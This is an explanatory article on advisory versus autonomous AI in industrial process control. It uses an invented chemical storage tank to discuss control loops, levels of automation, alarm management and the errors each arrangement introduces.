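# AI that advises and AI that acts in industrial operations: where people stay in the loop and which errors follow

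## How a plant is controlled and the two roles AI can take

Factories, refineries, mines, power stations and data centres run physical processes whose temperature, pressure, flow and level must stay within limits. For decades, automatic controllers have made most of the adjustments this requires, supervised by a few operators in a control room. Companies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), which in this setting mostly means software that has learned from past data how a process behaves. An AI system can advise an operator, who then decides whether to act (augmentation), or its output can go straight to the equipment without anyone approving each action (automation).

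Whether a plant uses AI to advise or to act affects what can go wrong. Bad advice does no harm until a person follows it, but people do follow it, and they also reject good advice. A bad command from an automatic controller takes effect at once, and the person who might have caught it may no longer be watching closely. The person's role in each case is easier to understand after seeing how a plant runs without AI.

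### A tank and its controls

The example here is an invented storage tank on a chemical site. Liquid flows in through a pipe with a valve and out to a production unit. A sensor measures the level as a percentage of the tank's height, and the target is 60 per cent. In normal running, the production unit draws 1 per cent of the tank every minute, and the half-open inlet valve lets in the same amount. The valve would let in 2 per cent a minute if it were fully open.

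A control loop holds the level steady. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, describes its parts. The sensor sends its measurement to a controller, which compares it with a set point (the target, here 60) and calculates a correction. An actuator, here the motor on the valve, makes the correction. The level then changes, the sensor measures the change, and the cycle repeats.

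The correction can come from a very simple rule. Suppose the controller computes

valve opening = 50 + 5 × (60 − level),

with everything in per cent. At a level of 58 the valve stands 60 per cent open and the tank slowly fills. At 70 the valve is shut. The rule has a known weakness. If the production unit starts drawing 1.2 per cent a minute for good, the valve has to stay at 60 per cent to keep up, and under this rule it stays there only while the level sits at 58. The tank settles two points short and remains there. Real controllers therefore add a term that keeps growing for as long as an error lasts, and often another that responds to how fast the level is moving. Engineers call the result proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, and it is the workhorse of the process industries.

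The operator sits at a screen, called the human-machine interface, watches the readings and changes set points. The operator normally leaves the valve to the control loop, but can switch the loop to manual and position the valve directly.

A site has hundreds or thousands of such loops. A distributed control system (DCS) connects them. Local controllers each run part of the process, while a supervisory computer sends them set points and collects their data. According to NIST, dividing the work this way limits how much of the plant a single fault can disrupt. Loops also nest, so that the output of one becomes the set point of another. Their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes, and no person could keep up with the faster ones.

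The historian and the dashboard also matter for AI. A historian is a central database of the plant's measurements, which may go back years. A dashboard displays readings, trends and calculated figures, often for people outside the control room. It does not operate any equipment by itself.

The tank has two protections against overflow. At 80 per cent a high-level alarm sounds, and at 90 per cent an interlock closes a shutoff valve on the inlet pipe, whatever the controller or the operator is doing. If the inlet valve jams wide open during normal running, the level rises one percentage point a minute. The alarm sounds after twenty minutes and the interlock acts ten minutes later. Without the interlock, the tank would overflow after another ten minutes. A safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) shows a tank with the same three layers: level control, a high-level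 alarm, and a "high-high" level that should preferably trigger automatic overfill protection.

The alarm and the interlock do different jobs. An alarm exists to get a person to do something in time, and HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises plants not to put an alarm on anything that does not deserve an operator's attention. An interlock needs no person. (Strictly, HSE's guidance on control systems uses "trip" for a device that acts once the process has crossed a limit, and "interlock" for one that blocks a dangerous command beforehand. Plant people commonly say interlock for both.)

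The interlock also has its own level sensor, simple logic and valve. A spring closes the valve if the power fails. This separate equipment protects the tank if the controller's sensor sticks. Suppose that sensor freezes at 55. The rule above then holds the inlet valve 75 per cent open, and the true level rises half a point a minute while every screen shows a steady 55. The alarm on this tank uses the same sensor, so it does not sound. The operator sees a level slightly below target and has no reason to intervene. The interlock still closes its valve at 90 because it uses a different sensor.

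HSE's figures allow a rough estimate of how much protection each layer provides. A plant may not claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. HSE assumes that an operator called on to act will fail one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best, where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If the tank's interlock fails one time in a hundred (an invented figure) and the failures are independent, the control loop fails dangerously every 11 years, the level reaches the interlock every 110 years, and the tank overflows once in 11,000 years. If the typical control failure is a stuck sensor that also silences the alarm, the operator provides no protection and the tank overflows once in 1,100 years. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it applies equally when an AI reads the sensor.

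### What was automatic before AI

PID control can only react, not prepare, because it uses only current and past errors. Suppose that at 15:00 the production unit starts a two-hour batch that draws 2.5 per cent of the tank a minute, while the inlet can supply at most 2 per cent. If the tank starts at 60 per cent, it runs dry before the batch ends, but if it starts at 75 per cent, it finishes about a tenth full. Somebody has to raise the set point well before 15:00, because filling the tank takes about half an hour.

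Plants automated this before the current wave of AI, using what engineers call advanced process control. Its most common form is model predictive control. An engineer gives the controller a model of the process. For the tank, the model is little more than an equation in which the level a minute from now equals the present level plus what comes in minus what goes out. The controller uses the model to predict the next few hours under different sequences of moves. It scores each sequence on, for example, how far it misses the target and how hard it works the valve, discards any that break a limit, and sends out only the first move of the best one. A minute later it starts again with new readings. Oil refineries have used controllers of this kind since around 1980. They typically adjust the set points of the PID loops rather than replace the loops.

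So a plant can be highly automated, and its controller can even plan ahead, without machine learning. The model predictive controller can handle the three o'clock batch if it has the production schedule and the engineer's equation is right.

Learned AI gets its model from data. Given a few years of the historian's records, it might predict the batch from the patterns that usually come before one, without a schedule. It can also learn a whole control policy. Chemical Processing's *AI on the Plant Floor Is Not What You Think It Is* (2026) describes how RoviSys, a firm that installs control systems, does this. Its engineers build a simulation of the process from historian data and spend weeks asking experienced operators how they run it. The AI then practises in the simulation by trial and error, called reinforcement learning, and the operators watch it work through a simulated day before it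 is used in the plant. Bryan DeBois of RoviSys says the simulation only has to match reality closely enough for the AI to learn from it. That is a supplier's view, and the hard part is judging how close the match must be.

In practice, learned policies differ from older methods in how well people can anticipate what the controller will do. Anyone can work out the PID rule's response to a level of 65 by hand. A model predictive controller takes more effort, but an engineer can still inspect the equation. A learned policy may be a network with a great many fitted numbers, and people have to test it to find out how it behaves in conditions absent from the data. HSE's guidance, which rests on standards from the 1990s, distinguishes between software that advises operators and software that controls the process. It describes expert systems (an older kind of AI, built from rules) as normally tools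 to support operators, and it calls putting a learning system in direct control of a process "novel", to be allowed only with an adequate assessment of the risks. Learning systems have become far more common since, but the caution concerned whether the output went to an operator or straight to the process, not how clever the software was.

### Stages and levels

Dividing plant AI into systems that advise and systems that act is rather coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual finer scheme, intended as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages that roughly match the steps a person goes through: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree.

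For the tank, acquiring information means reading the level and the flows. With no automation, an operator walks out and looks at a gauge. With more automation, the DCS collects every reading and shows the unusual ones at the top of the screen.

Analysis turns readings into a statement about the process but does not yet recommend what to do. The alarm does this crudely, by comparing one number with one limit. A learned system might display a forecast that the tank will run dry at about 4:50.

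Choosing an action means picking a remedy, such as raising the set point to 75, starting the batch later or running it more slowly. With the set point at 75, however, the level would reach the alarm in five minutes instead of twenty if the inlet valve jammed open. An operator who knows that the valve has been sticking all week might well prefer to start the batch late.

Carrying out the action, which means writing 75 into the controller and moving the valve, is the part that has physical effects.

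Each stage can be automated to a different degree. An operator may notice foam in the tank, which no sensor measures, decide to empty it, and press a button that starts an automatic draining sequence. The person diagnoses the problem and chooses the response, and the machine carries it out. With an ordinary alarm, the machine detects the problem and a person acts on it. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them. Once a machine forecasts the demand for a batch, the operator no longer works it out but has to judge whether the forecast is believable, which is a different skill.

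The choosing stage is commonly divided into levels using a ladder that is older than the four stages. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people control the arms and sensors of remote undersea vehicles. The ladder has ten rungs, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything, and the upper ones differ mainly in how much the computer reports to the person afterwards. Five rungs are enough for most industrial purposes, and the table applies them to the tank on the afternoon of the batch.

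| Level | What the operator gets | If the operator does nothing | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine offers options | The predicted lowest level for set points of 60, 70 and 75 | Set point stays at 60 | Augmentation |
| Machine recommends one | A message: raise the set point to 75 by 14:15 | Set point stays at 60 | Augmentation |
| Machine acts if approved | The same message with an "accept" button that sends 75 to the DCS | Set point stays at 60 | Augmentation |
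| Machine acts unless vetoed | Notice of a change to 75 at 14:15, with a "cancel" button | Set point goes to 75 | Automation |
| Machine acts alone | The new set point, perhaps with an entry in a log | Set point goes to 75 | Automation |

Augmentation and automation differ in the third column. Under augmentation, nothing happens unless the operator approves, while under automation the system acts unless the operator vetoes. The two look almost the same on a screen, with one button each, and may run on identical software. If the operator is on the phone at 14:15, a tank that needs approval stays at 60 and may run dry, whereas one with a veto button fills to 75 even if the valve has been sticking all week.

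Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, define these roles more strictly. Using driving as their example, they define each level of automation by the set of actions open to it. For the tank, the set for an AI that only recommends contains only "show a message". The set for an AI that acts alone also contains "write a set point", which an engineer can limit further, for instance to values between 50 and 75. This definition can be checked against the wiring and the software permissions, without relying on the product brochure.

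Vendors' labels need checking. RoviSys calls its product "autonomous AI", but in the arrangement that Chemical Processing describes, the system's decisions appear on a display beside the operator's own screen, in what the firm itself calls a decision-support capacity. On that description, the product is augmentation. Academic terms can also differ from the ones used here. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reserves "automation" for machines that follow fixed rules and uses "autonomy" for AI that performs tasks independently. That distinction concerns how the machine works internally. By the definition in the table, a PID loop and a learned controller are both automation if they move the valve without an operator's approval.

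Researchers also describe a system's degree of automation, which is how much of the work across all four stages the machine does. The degree is higher when there is more automation at a later stage or a higher level within one stage. This definition gives no way to weigh forecasting against control, so it can't rank an excellent forecasting system with no access to the valve against a crude controller with full access to it. Shneiderman (2020) separates the level of automation from the level of human control, so a system could have a lot of both.

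### In, on and out of the loop

The three common phrases for a person's role correspond to levels on the same ladder. A human is in the loop when a person must approve or carry out each action, which covers the first three rows of the table. NIST uses the phrase for monitoring systems in which sensors are connected to actuators only through a person. For example, a sensor reports that a server room is too hot, and control-room staff switch on the spare air conditioning.

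A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The veto row belongs here, and so does the last row if someone is actually watching and has the time and means to intervene. Otherwise, the human is out of the loop. Psychologists also use "out of the loop" to describe an operator who is officially supervising but has lost track of what the process is doing.

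All three phrases describe a person's relation to a single action, and it is a mistake to apply them to a whole plant. At 14:10 on the day of the batch, the tank's operator is in the loop for the set point, because the AI's recommendation of 75 needs the operator's answer. The same operator is on the loop for the inlet valve, which the PID controller adjusts every second or so and which the operator could take over by switching to manual. The operator is out of the loop for the interlock, which will close the shutoff valve at 90 per cent without anyone's permission. On a well-run site, nobody can disable the interlock without authorisation and a written record.

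This mixture departs from the rule people often propose for AI, which is to keep humans in charge wherever the stakes are highest. Liu and Xu would give AI full authority over low-risk routine tasks, have it make proposals under human supervision at moderate risk, and limit it to a supporting role where the risk is high. On the tank, the interlock takes the highest-stakes action without human involvement. The two positions are compatible only because the interlock is so simple. It compares one measurement with one limit, technicians can test it from end to end, and its task requires no understanding of batches. HSE likewise prefers simple protective technology to complex. A learned controller has none of these advantages, so the interlock's long record of acting alone does not justify letting the AI do the same.

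The mix of human and automatic control can also change during a shift. The operator may put the inlet valve in manual while a fitter works on it, and for that hour a person does what the PID loop normally does. Engineers can also program an AI to step back under conditions they choose in advance. DeBois gives the example of a system that recognises a new product on the line from its product code and hands control back to the operator. On the tank, an operator who has followed the AI's set points for months would then have to work one out alone, for a liquid the plant has never stored before.

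## Theory: what separates advising from acting, and how sensors and dashboards move the line

On Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, and on most later scales, each step that gives the machine more control takes some away from the person. Some theorists reject this trade-off. Others doubt that advising and acting stay separate for long, or that "the loop" is a sensible way to describe either. The dispute matters in a plant because new sensors, screens and alarms can shift decisions from people to machines even when nobody has chosen to automate anything.

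### One scale from person to machine

Single scales are still used because they are convenient. The car industry sorts self-driving systems into six levels, from no automation to full autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) grades the risks of AI agents (software that carries out tasks in many steps) and has five levels. These run from "operator", a user who directs every action, to "observer", one who can only watch. Higher levels call for stricter controls.

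The best defence of using a single scale comes from *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much freedom software developers give AI. The paper considers the four stages proposed by Parasuraman and colleagues but uses one five-level scale instead, because giving each task one level makes it possible to compare tasks that have little in common.

Some evidence also supports the trade-off itself. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, summarises earlier research showing that users generally know less about what a machine is doing as automation rises, and that people feel less in control of a robot as it becomes more autonomous. The study also cites the counter-argument that a robot's independence need not reduce a person's power over it, for instance when that person programs the robot's behaviour themselves.

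Like the phrases about loops, a single scale can describe one decision at a time but not a whole plant. Even for one decision, a position on the scale shows only who decides and who acts, not how much the person influences the result.

### Control of the valve and control of the level

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks the ladder has misled designers for decades. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) replaces it with two axes, one for computer automation and one for human control. A mousetrap is low on both. A piano is high on human control and low on automation, and an airbag is the reverse, since nobody could approve its firing in time. Shneiderman wants most complex systems to be high on both, which a single scale cannot represent.

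Shneiderman's simplest example is a thermostat. The resident sees the current temperature, sets a new one, hears the heating start, and leaves the device to hold the room at that temperature. The tank works the same way. An operator who moves the inlet valve by hand has complete control of the valve but rather poor control of the level, because the production unit's demand keeps changing. If the operator gives the PID loop a set point instead, they give up control of the valve and get a steadier level. Whether human control has increased therefore depends on whether one means control of the valve or of the level. Shneiderman is right that automation can increase a person's control over the result, but the older view is also right that the operator gives something up, and that loss matters when someone has to work the valve by hand.

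Another of his examples shows how human control can shift from one person to another. He compares four designs for a device that gives pain medication to hospital patients. A plain drip delivers a fixed amount. A more automated version chooses doses from sensor data but cannot sense pain. A third lets the patient squeeze a trigger, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses. His preferred version keeps the trigger, uses machine learning to choose safe doses, and adds a hospital control centre that monitors hundreds of devices. This may well be the best of the four, but it can withhold a dose the patient requests, and part of the human control has moved from the patient to the hospital. The same happens in a plant when an engineer limits the tank's set point to values between 50 and 75, which gives the engineer more control and the operator less.

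A single action still requires a choice between automating and augmenting, although Shneiderman treats that old debate as obsolete on the grounds that good design can do both. If the operator is on the phone at 14:15, the set point either changes to 75 or stays at 60, and his framework doesn't remove the need to choose which. It is more useful for examining what else the operator can see, set and reverse.

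Shneiderman's framework is also hard to test. He lists objective measures of control and autonomy as work still to do, so nobody can yet show that a particular plant system belongs in the corner he favours. His successful examples are mostly mature devices such as lifts, cameras and dishwashers. He most wants both kinds of control for poorly understood tasks, which he places at the research frontier. Speed is another limit. Liu and Xu, who build on his framework, give the example of trading algorithms that could upset a market before any trader reacts, so the traders' authority would be only nominal. When the tank's valve jams, the operator has ten minutes between the high-level alarm and the interlock, which is long enough to act. The PID loop makes a move about once a second, too fast for anyone to veto individual moves, so the operator can only switch it off.

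### Advice that turns into automation

A scale or a pair of axes describes a system at one moment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, Raisch and Krakowski (2021) follow a system over time and argue that augmentation and automation each lead to the other.

The argument starts with a task whose rules nobody has written down. A firm cannot automate it directly, so experts work alongside a learning system. The system proposes patterns, the experts throw out the spurious ones, and the model improves. If it becomes reliable enough, the firm removes the experts from that task. When conditions later change, the model's performance declines and the firm has to bring people back to work out new rules.

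Two companies illustrate this. At the bank JP Morgan Chase, personnel managers spent a year working with an AI system to find reliable predictors of job performance and remove biased ones, and the bank then automated the assessment of candidates. At Symrise, a fragrance maker, master perfumers worked for two years with a system that searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances, and the company then automated the generation of new formulas. Automating that task created new work before and after it, in which the machine augmented the perfumers. They had to enter the customer's requirements first, then choose and refine a formula, sometimes over hundreds of rounds with the machine.

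Raisch and Krakowski warn against favouring either automation or augmentation for its own sake. Firms that only automate lose the people who could change the process later. Those that insist on augmentation pay for continual rounds of joint learning, keep human biases in the results, and may put more money into a project after it fails.

How far this applies to a plant depends on the task. The paper limits its argument to management and accepts that a firm can automate well-structured routine work from written rules. Operators did not need two years of advice from a PID loop before trusting it, for example. A learned controller is closer to the management case, because much of what it has to reproduce is experienced operators' unwritten knowledge. Industrial firms have followed the same path. Google, in cooling its data centres, and the Japanese refiner ENEOS, at a chemical plant, both moved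 from advice to direct control, as a later section describes. Still, the paper's two business cases, taken from other writers' accounts, can show only that the cycle happens, not how many firms stop at advice.

The DCS can log each time the operator accepts or rejects a recommended set point for the tank. If the log showed after six months that operators had accepted 97 per cent of recommendations, a manager could reasonably ask whether they still need to approve each one. But the log entry is the same whether an operator checked the production schedule or pressed "accept" to clear the screen, so the acceptance rate by itself is weak evidence that the advice was right.

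### Does a decision have a loop?

The weakness of that log is similar to a concern Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) raise in *Humanwashing*. The title, adapted from "greenwashing", refers to the habit of mentioning a "human in the loop" to make an AI system sound safe, without explaining what the human does or whether it has any effect.

Wilson and colleagues object first to the word "loop". In a control loop, a sensor sends back the new level after each correction, so a person who joins the loop can see what the correction did. Most AI decision systems have no such return path. A lending system, for example, takes in information about an applicant from many places and issues a decision, but the result does not routinely go back to those places. Wilson and colleagues therefore think we can learn nothing from the metaphor about how the person and the machine combine. They add that the combination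 often disappoints, citing Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone.

They explicitly accept sensor-and-actuator control as a real loop, so by their argument the tank's operator is in one. But the argument does apply to other advice in the same plant. If a technician replaces a pump bearing on a model's recommendation and throws the old one away, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. The recommendation looks like a set-point recommendation on the screen, but the technician and the model can learn much less from the result.

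Wilson and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "in the loop". Someone kept in the loop by a friend receives information and isn't expected to act, while a person in a control loop has to do something. They describe monitoring as passive by default and automated action as active by default, a distinction close to the one between augmentation and automation. But they treat the default as only one feature among many, and would also ask what the person can see, when the person can step in, and whether stepping in makes any difference. Defining "in the loop" narrowly, as a person having to approve or carry out each action, specifies only the default. In a plant, the answers to the other questions depend largely on the instruments.

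### From a sensor to a recommendation

Before the tank had sensors, an operator walked out to it, read a gauge on its side, noticed any foam or odd noises, and adjusted the valve.

A level sensor lets operators see the tank's level from the control room. At one reading a second, it also sends the data historian 86,400 readings a day, which can be used to train a model. Nobody has automated a decision yet, but operators have less reason to walk out to the tank, so they and any future AI will rely on the same sensor. The record will show that operators kept the level at 55 for a week in March, but not that they did so because the valve was sticking, so a model trained on it may learn to copy what they did without learning why.

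An engineer, or increasingly a piece of software, then chooses what the dashboard shows. A site with thousands of measurements cannot fit them all on a screen, so perhaps twenty go on the main view and the rest go behind menus. This choice affects what people do, because operators seldom act on a trend they have not seen. It therefore makes the line that Wilson and colleagues draw between passive information and active control less clear. If the main view leaves out the valve's position, a sticking valve goes unnoticed and by default nothing happens, even though no machine has issued a command.

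An alarm threshold turns a measurement, such as "the level is 81", into a judgment that "the level is too high". An engineer made that judgment months earlier by typing 80 into a configuration table. If the valve jams open during normal running, an alarm at 80 leaves ten minutes before the interlock acts. Raising the threshold to 85 would prevent some needless alarms but cut this to five minutes.

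Alarms that are individually reliable can still produce too many false alarms together. Suppose a site has 1,000 alarms, and each goes off falsely once in 100 days. That is a good record for a single alarm, but together they produce ten false alarms a day. If they also catch one real problem a week, the operator hears seventy false alarms for every true one. Doubling the number of equally reliable alarms doubles the number of false ones. Keeping the total at ten a day with 10,000 alarms would require each to go off falsely only once in 1,000 days.

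The last step is a model that turns judgments into recommendations. It might use the level, the flows and the hour of the day to recommend a set point of 75. Operators used to notice a problem, work out its cause and choose a remedy, but now they decide whether to agree with the recommendation. This is still augmentation, but whether they have time to think before answering can be calculated.

### More advice than attention

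Engineers had this problem with alarms long before AI. The standard references are EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide from an association of industrial equipment users known as EEMUA 191, and ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), an American standard known as ISA-18.2. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* summarises the EEMUA 191 targets as an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes per operator in steady running, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The site adds that many hazardous plants would struggle to meet either figure.

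These limits apply to each operator's console because they depend on how long one person needs to handle an alarm. ISA-18.2, as quoted in exida's *Evaluating alarm system performance in a multi operator control room*, includes the time to detect the alarm, diagnose the situation, correct it and confirm that the correction worked. The IChemE Safety Centre's guidance, *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), puts the average at ten minutes. Taken literally, this means an operator who gets one alarm every ten minutes has no time for anything else, so the target is close to a maximum. The guidance rates about two alarms in ten minutes as sub-optimal and anything above that as poor. It defines an alarm flood as more alarms than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. Such floods recur in the accident investigations covered in a later section.

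According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the numbers are based largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote the guidance. The magazine says the guidance also treats 12 new alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term.

By that standard, ten false alarms a day are not a burden, since the target allows 144 alarms. But they make the operator less likely to believe the next one. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators who get too many alarms in steady running stop believing them and get used to ignoring them.

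Even good recommendations take time to review. Suppose an AI system produces one every five minutes around the clock, and a person needs two minutes to review it properly by looking at the trend, checking the schedule and perhaps calling the production unit. That makes 288 recommendations a day, which take 576 minutes, or 9.6 hours, to review. The share of one person's time spent on review is the review time divided by the interval between recommendations, and the table shows it for other rates.

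| One recommendation every | Number a day | Review at two minutes each | Share of one operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | about 29 | about 1 hour | 4% |
| 20 minutes | 72 | 2.4 hours | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 9.6 hours | 40% |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 48 hours | 200% |

One client of the consultancy exida rated 40 per cent of an operator's time spent on alarms as "normal", 10 per cent as good and 4 per cent as excellent. A single advisory system at five-minute intervals would use up the 40 per cent before any alarm sounded, and three would take more than all of one operator's time. Each would also interrupt the operator 12 times an hour, the most that the guidance considers manageable for alarms.

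With 288 recommendations a day, the operator is most likely to cut back on reviewing them. At five seconds each, they take 24 minutes. This still counts as augmentation because a human approves each action, but the AI effectively controls the tank after a short delay, while the log names the operator as the decision-maker. This can be less safe than open automation, because engineers who know that a controller acts alone have a reason to limit what it may do. If everyone believes that an operator is checking, those limits can seem unnecessary.

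The company may instead remove the approval step, since operators can't approve each recommendation individually when one arrives every minute. The AI then writes set points to the DCS, within limits if the engineers are careful, and the operator watches and can step in.

A company can also cut the number of recommendations, for instance by showing only those that change the set point by more than five points. This is often sensible because it gives the operator time to review those that remain, but software then determines which decisions the operator gets to make.

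### What operators see at Petromidia

Software did this with alarms in a recent project at Petromidia, Romania's largest refinery. According to a case study from its supplier, Emerson (2026), the refinery's control system was producing more than two million alarms a month in normal operation, or about 46 a minute across the site. Some alarms stayed on permanently, and others switched on and off repeatedly without providing useful information.

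Emerson's software reads the alarm records from the distributed control system (DCS) at the Petromidia refinery and ranks the alarms that contribute most to the total. A fairly small number of alarms accounted for a disproportionate share. Engineering teams at the refinery then tested proposed changes to alarm limits, priorities and suppression rules (which keep an alarm from sounding even when its condition is true) against plant data, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery* reports. The monthly total fell below 50,000 alarms.

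Operators can hardly have been reading 46 alarms a minute, so cutting most of them probably gave them back some control. The claim by Emerson, the supplier, that the refinery now meets EEMUA 191 is harder to accept. Emerson puts the new rate at about 3.5 alarms per operator every ten minutes and says this is within recommended limits. That is well below the limit of ten for upsets, but above the limit of one that the same case study gives for steady operation. The rate, about 21 alarms an hour, also exceeds the 12 an hour that the guidance treats as manageable over the long term.

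This project involves both advising and acting, at different times. When the engineers assess a proposed change, the software advises and people decide. Once the change is in place, it applies automatically to every later alarm of that kind, and the operator on shift does not approve each silence. The engineers' judgment therefore matters a great deal, because a frequent alarm can still be useful. Suppose the invented tank's sticking valve sets off the high-level alarm every day. The alarm would rank high on a list of nuisances. Moving its threshold from 80 to 85 would quieten it but halve the time operators have before the interlock acts. Repairing the valve would quieten it without shortening that time. Emerson's figures measure how many alarms went away, not whether operators now catch more of the real problems.

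The same refinery has automated control much further. Since 2020, its advanced process control has calculated unit settings every minute, and operators who used to adjust temperatures, pressures and flows now set targets for product quality. The parent company calls the system a digital autopilot and credits it with more than $2.5 million in combined operational benefits and cost reductions in 2025. As with Shneiderman's thermostat, people control the result but no longer choose the individual settings. By the arithmetic above, they could not have reviewed each of those settings individually.

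### When control goes back to people

Instrumentation mostly moves decisions towards machines, but it can also return them to people. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, writes that AI may perform poorly on data unlike its training data and that wrong inputs can disrupt what it learns. A plant that wants people to take over must first detect such cases.

In the earlier example, the level sensor freezes at 55 while the true level rises by half a point a minute. With flow meters on both pipes, software can calculate that rise by subtracting the outflow from the inflow. After ten minutes, the calculated level is 60 while the sensor still shows 55. If engineers have set the software to alert the operator at a gap of five points, the alert arrives an hour before the level reaches the interlock at 90.

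The extra instruments can fail as well. A flow meter that reads half a point a minute too high would produce the same gap after ten minutes, even if the level sensor were working correctly. The operator then knows only that at least one of the three instruments is wrong, and may have to walk out and look at the gauge.

Conditions outside the training range are harder to catch. If the historian's record contains draws of between 0.8 and 2.5 per cent a minute, a simple check can stop the AI when the draw reaches 3 per cent. The same check would miss a high draw from a nearly empty tank, if each is common but the two have never occurred together. It would also miss foam, which no sensor measures. The AI can hand back only the problems its engineers gave it a way to detect, so it may keep running in an unusual situation that passes every check.

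The handover needs a plan for when nobody answers. Hajnorouzi and colleagues describe a driver-support system that gives a slight alert if it detects inattention early and brakes by itself if the driver does not respond. On the tank, the AI could ask the operator for a set point and, after ten minutes without a reply, leave the PID loop at 60. Control then passes to the PID loop, a simpler system, which is often safer than leaving a complicated one in charge in a situation it wasn't trained for.

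People who are given control must also be able to use it. Raisch and Krakowski's cycle depends on a firm being able to return to augmentation when conditions change, but they warn that automation erodes the skills needed to do so. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation, the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, is an extreme case. Its automatic flight-control system relied on a single sensor to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, the manual did not mention the system, and nobody had trained the pilots to override it.

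## Theory: which errors each role removes and which it introduces

The table lists the main errors that advising and acting each remove and introduce, as they would appear on the tank.

| Role | Error | Effect of the role | On the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Missed signal | Reduces | Software flags a valve that responds late |
| Advice | Slow diagnosis | Reduces | A message names the jammed valve within a minute |
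| Advice | Automation bias | Adds | The operator accepts 75 while the valve is sticking |
| Advice | Wrongful rejection | Adds | The operator rejects 75 and the tank runs dry |
| Advice | Delay | Adds | The operator approves 75 after the batch has started |
| Advice | Conflicting guidance | Adds | One program recommends 75 and another 55 |
| Direct control | Slip | Removes | Nobody types 57 for 75 |
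| Direct control | Lapse | Removes | Nobody forgets the 14:15 change |
| Direct control | Differences between shifts | Removes | Nights and days run the tank at the same level |
| Direct control | Fast repeated error | Adds | The controller writes a wrong set point every minute |
| Direct control | Action on bad sensor data | Adds | The controller keeps filling because its sensor reads 55 |
| Direct control | Mode confusion | Adds | The operator thinks the AI has the valve, which is in manual |
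| Direct control | Loss of skill | Adds | After a year nobody on shift can manage a batch by hand |

### What advice changes

Advice helps most with noticing problems. An operator can watch perhaps twenty measurements on the main view, while software can read every measurement each second. If the inlet valve starts to respond half a minute late, the level trend hardly changes, but a program that compares the valve's command with the flow can flag the delay in the first week.

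Advice can also shorten a diagnosis. When the high-level alarm sounds because the valve has jammed open, the operator has ten minutes before the interlock acts. To the operator, the cause could equally be a bad sensor, which calls for a different response. If finding the cause takes the operator six minutes alone but one minute with an on-screen message, the message raises the time left to act from four minutes to nine.

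The best-known drawback of AI that advises is automation bias. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) calls following a wrong recommendation a commission error, and its experiments suggest three ways this happens. If the AI wrongly recommends 75 while the valve is sticking, one operator might never open the valve's trend, another might see the lag there but assume the software allowed for it, and a third might look at the lag without taking it in. Making operators open the trend before they can press "accept" would help only the first. The next section covers simulator experiments on how often people make such errors.

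The absence of a warning can also mislead people. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes omission errors, in which people fail to act because the automation hasn't alerted them. If the AI usually announces batches, operators may stop reading the production schedule and so fail to fill the tank when the AI misses a batch.

Wrongful rejection is the opposite mistake. The AI recommends 75 because the afternoon's readings resemble those before earlier batches. The schedule on the operator's other screen is out of date and shows no batch, so the operator reasonably rejects the advice, and the tank runs dry at about 4:50. Other rejections depend less on evidence. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers, describes a laboratory experiment in which people felt they contributed too little when the automation was far better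 than they were. Such people may step in more often than they should.

Approval also takes time, and good advice can become useless before it is approved. If the operator approves the change at 14:50 instead of 14:15, the tank still gets to about 69 per cent before the batch begins, which is enough. If the operator approves it at 15:10, the tank runs dry at about the same time as it would have without any advice, because the falling level has already opened the valve almost fully under the old set point.

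Conflicting guidance appears once a plant has more than one adviser. The forecasting system recommends 75 because a batch is coming, while an energy-saving program from another supplier recommends 55 because pumping is expensive until six o'clock. Each recommendation may be right for its own goal, but the operator now has to settle a disagreement that did not exist before the company bought the software.

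### What direct control changes

An operator who means to type 75 but types 57 has made a slip, and one who means to raise the set point at 14:15 but takes a phone call and forgets has had a lapse. A working controller makes neither error. It also does not run the tank at 55 by day and 65 by night because two crews have different habits. But people still type in its limits and schedules. An engineer who enters a lower limit of 5 instead of 50 has made the same kind of slip as the operator, and the wrong limit stays in force until somebody finds it.

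A controller's own errors tend to repeat. An operator might make ten decisions about the tank in a shift, while a learned controller that writes a set point every minute makes 480 in eight hours. If 2 per cent of those are wrong, that is about ten errors a shift, and they will probably come in a run, because similar readings produce similar outputs. For example, the AI may have learned that a certain dip in flow comes before a batch. If maintenance causes the same dip, the set point stays wrong until the job ends. If the company has copied the controller to twelve tanks, all twelve have the same flaw, whereas twelve operators seldom make the same mistake at the same time.

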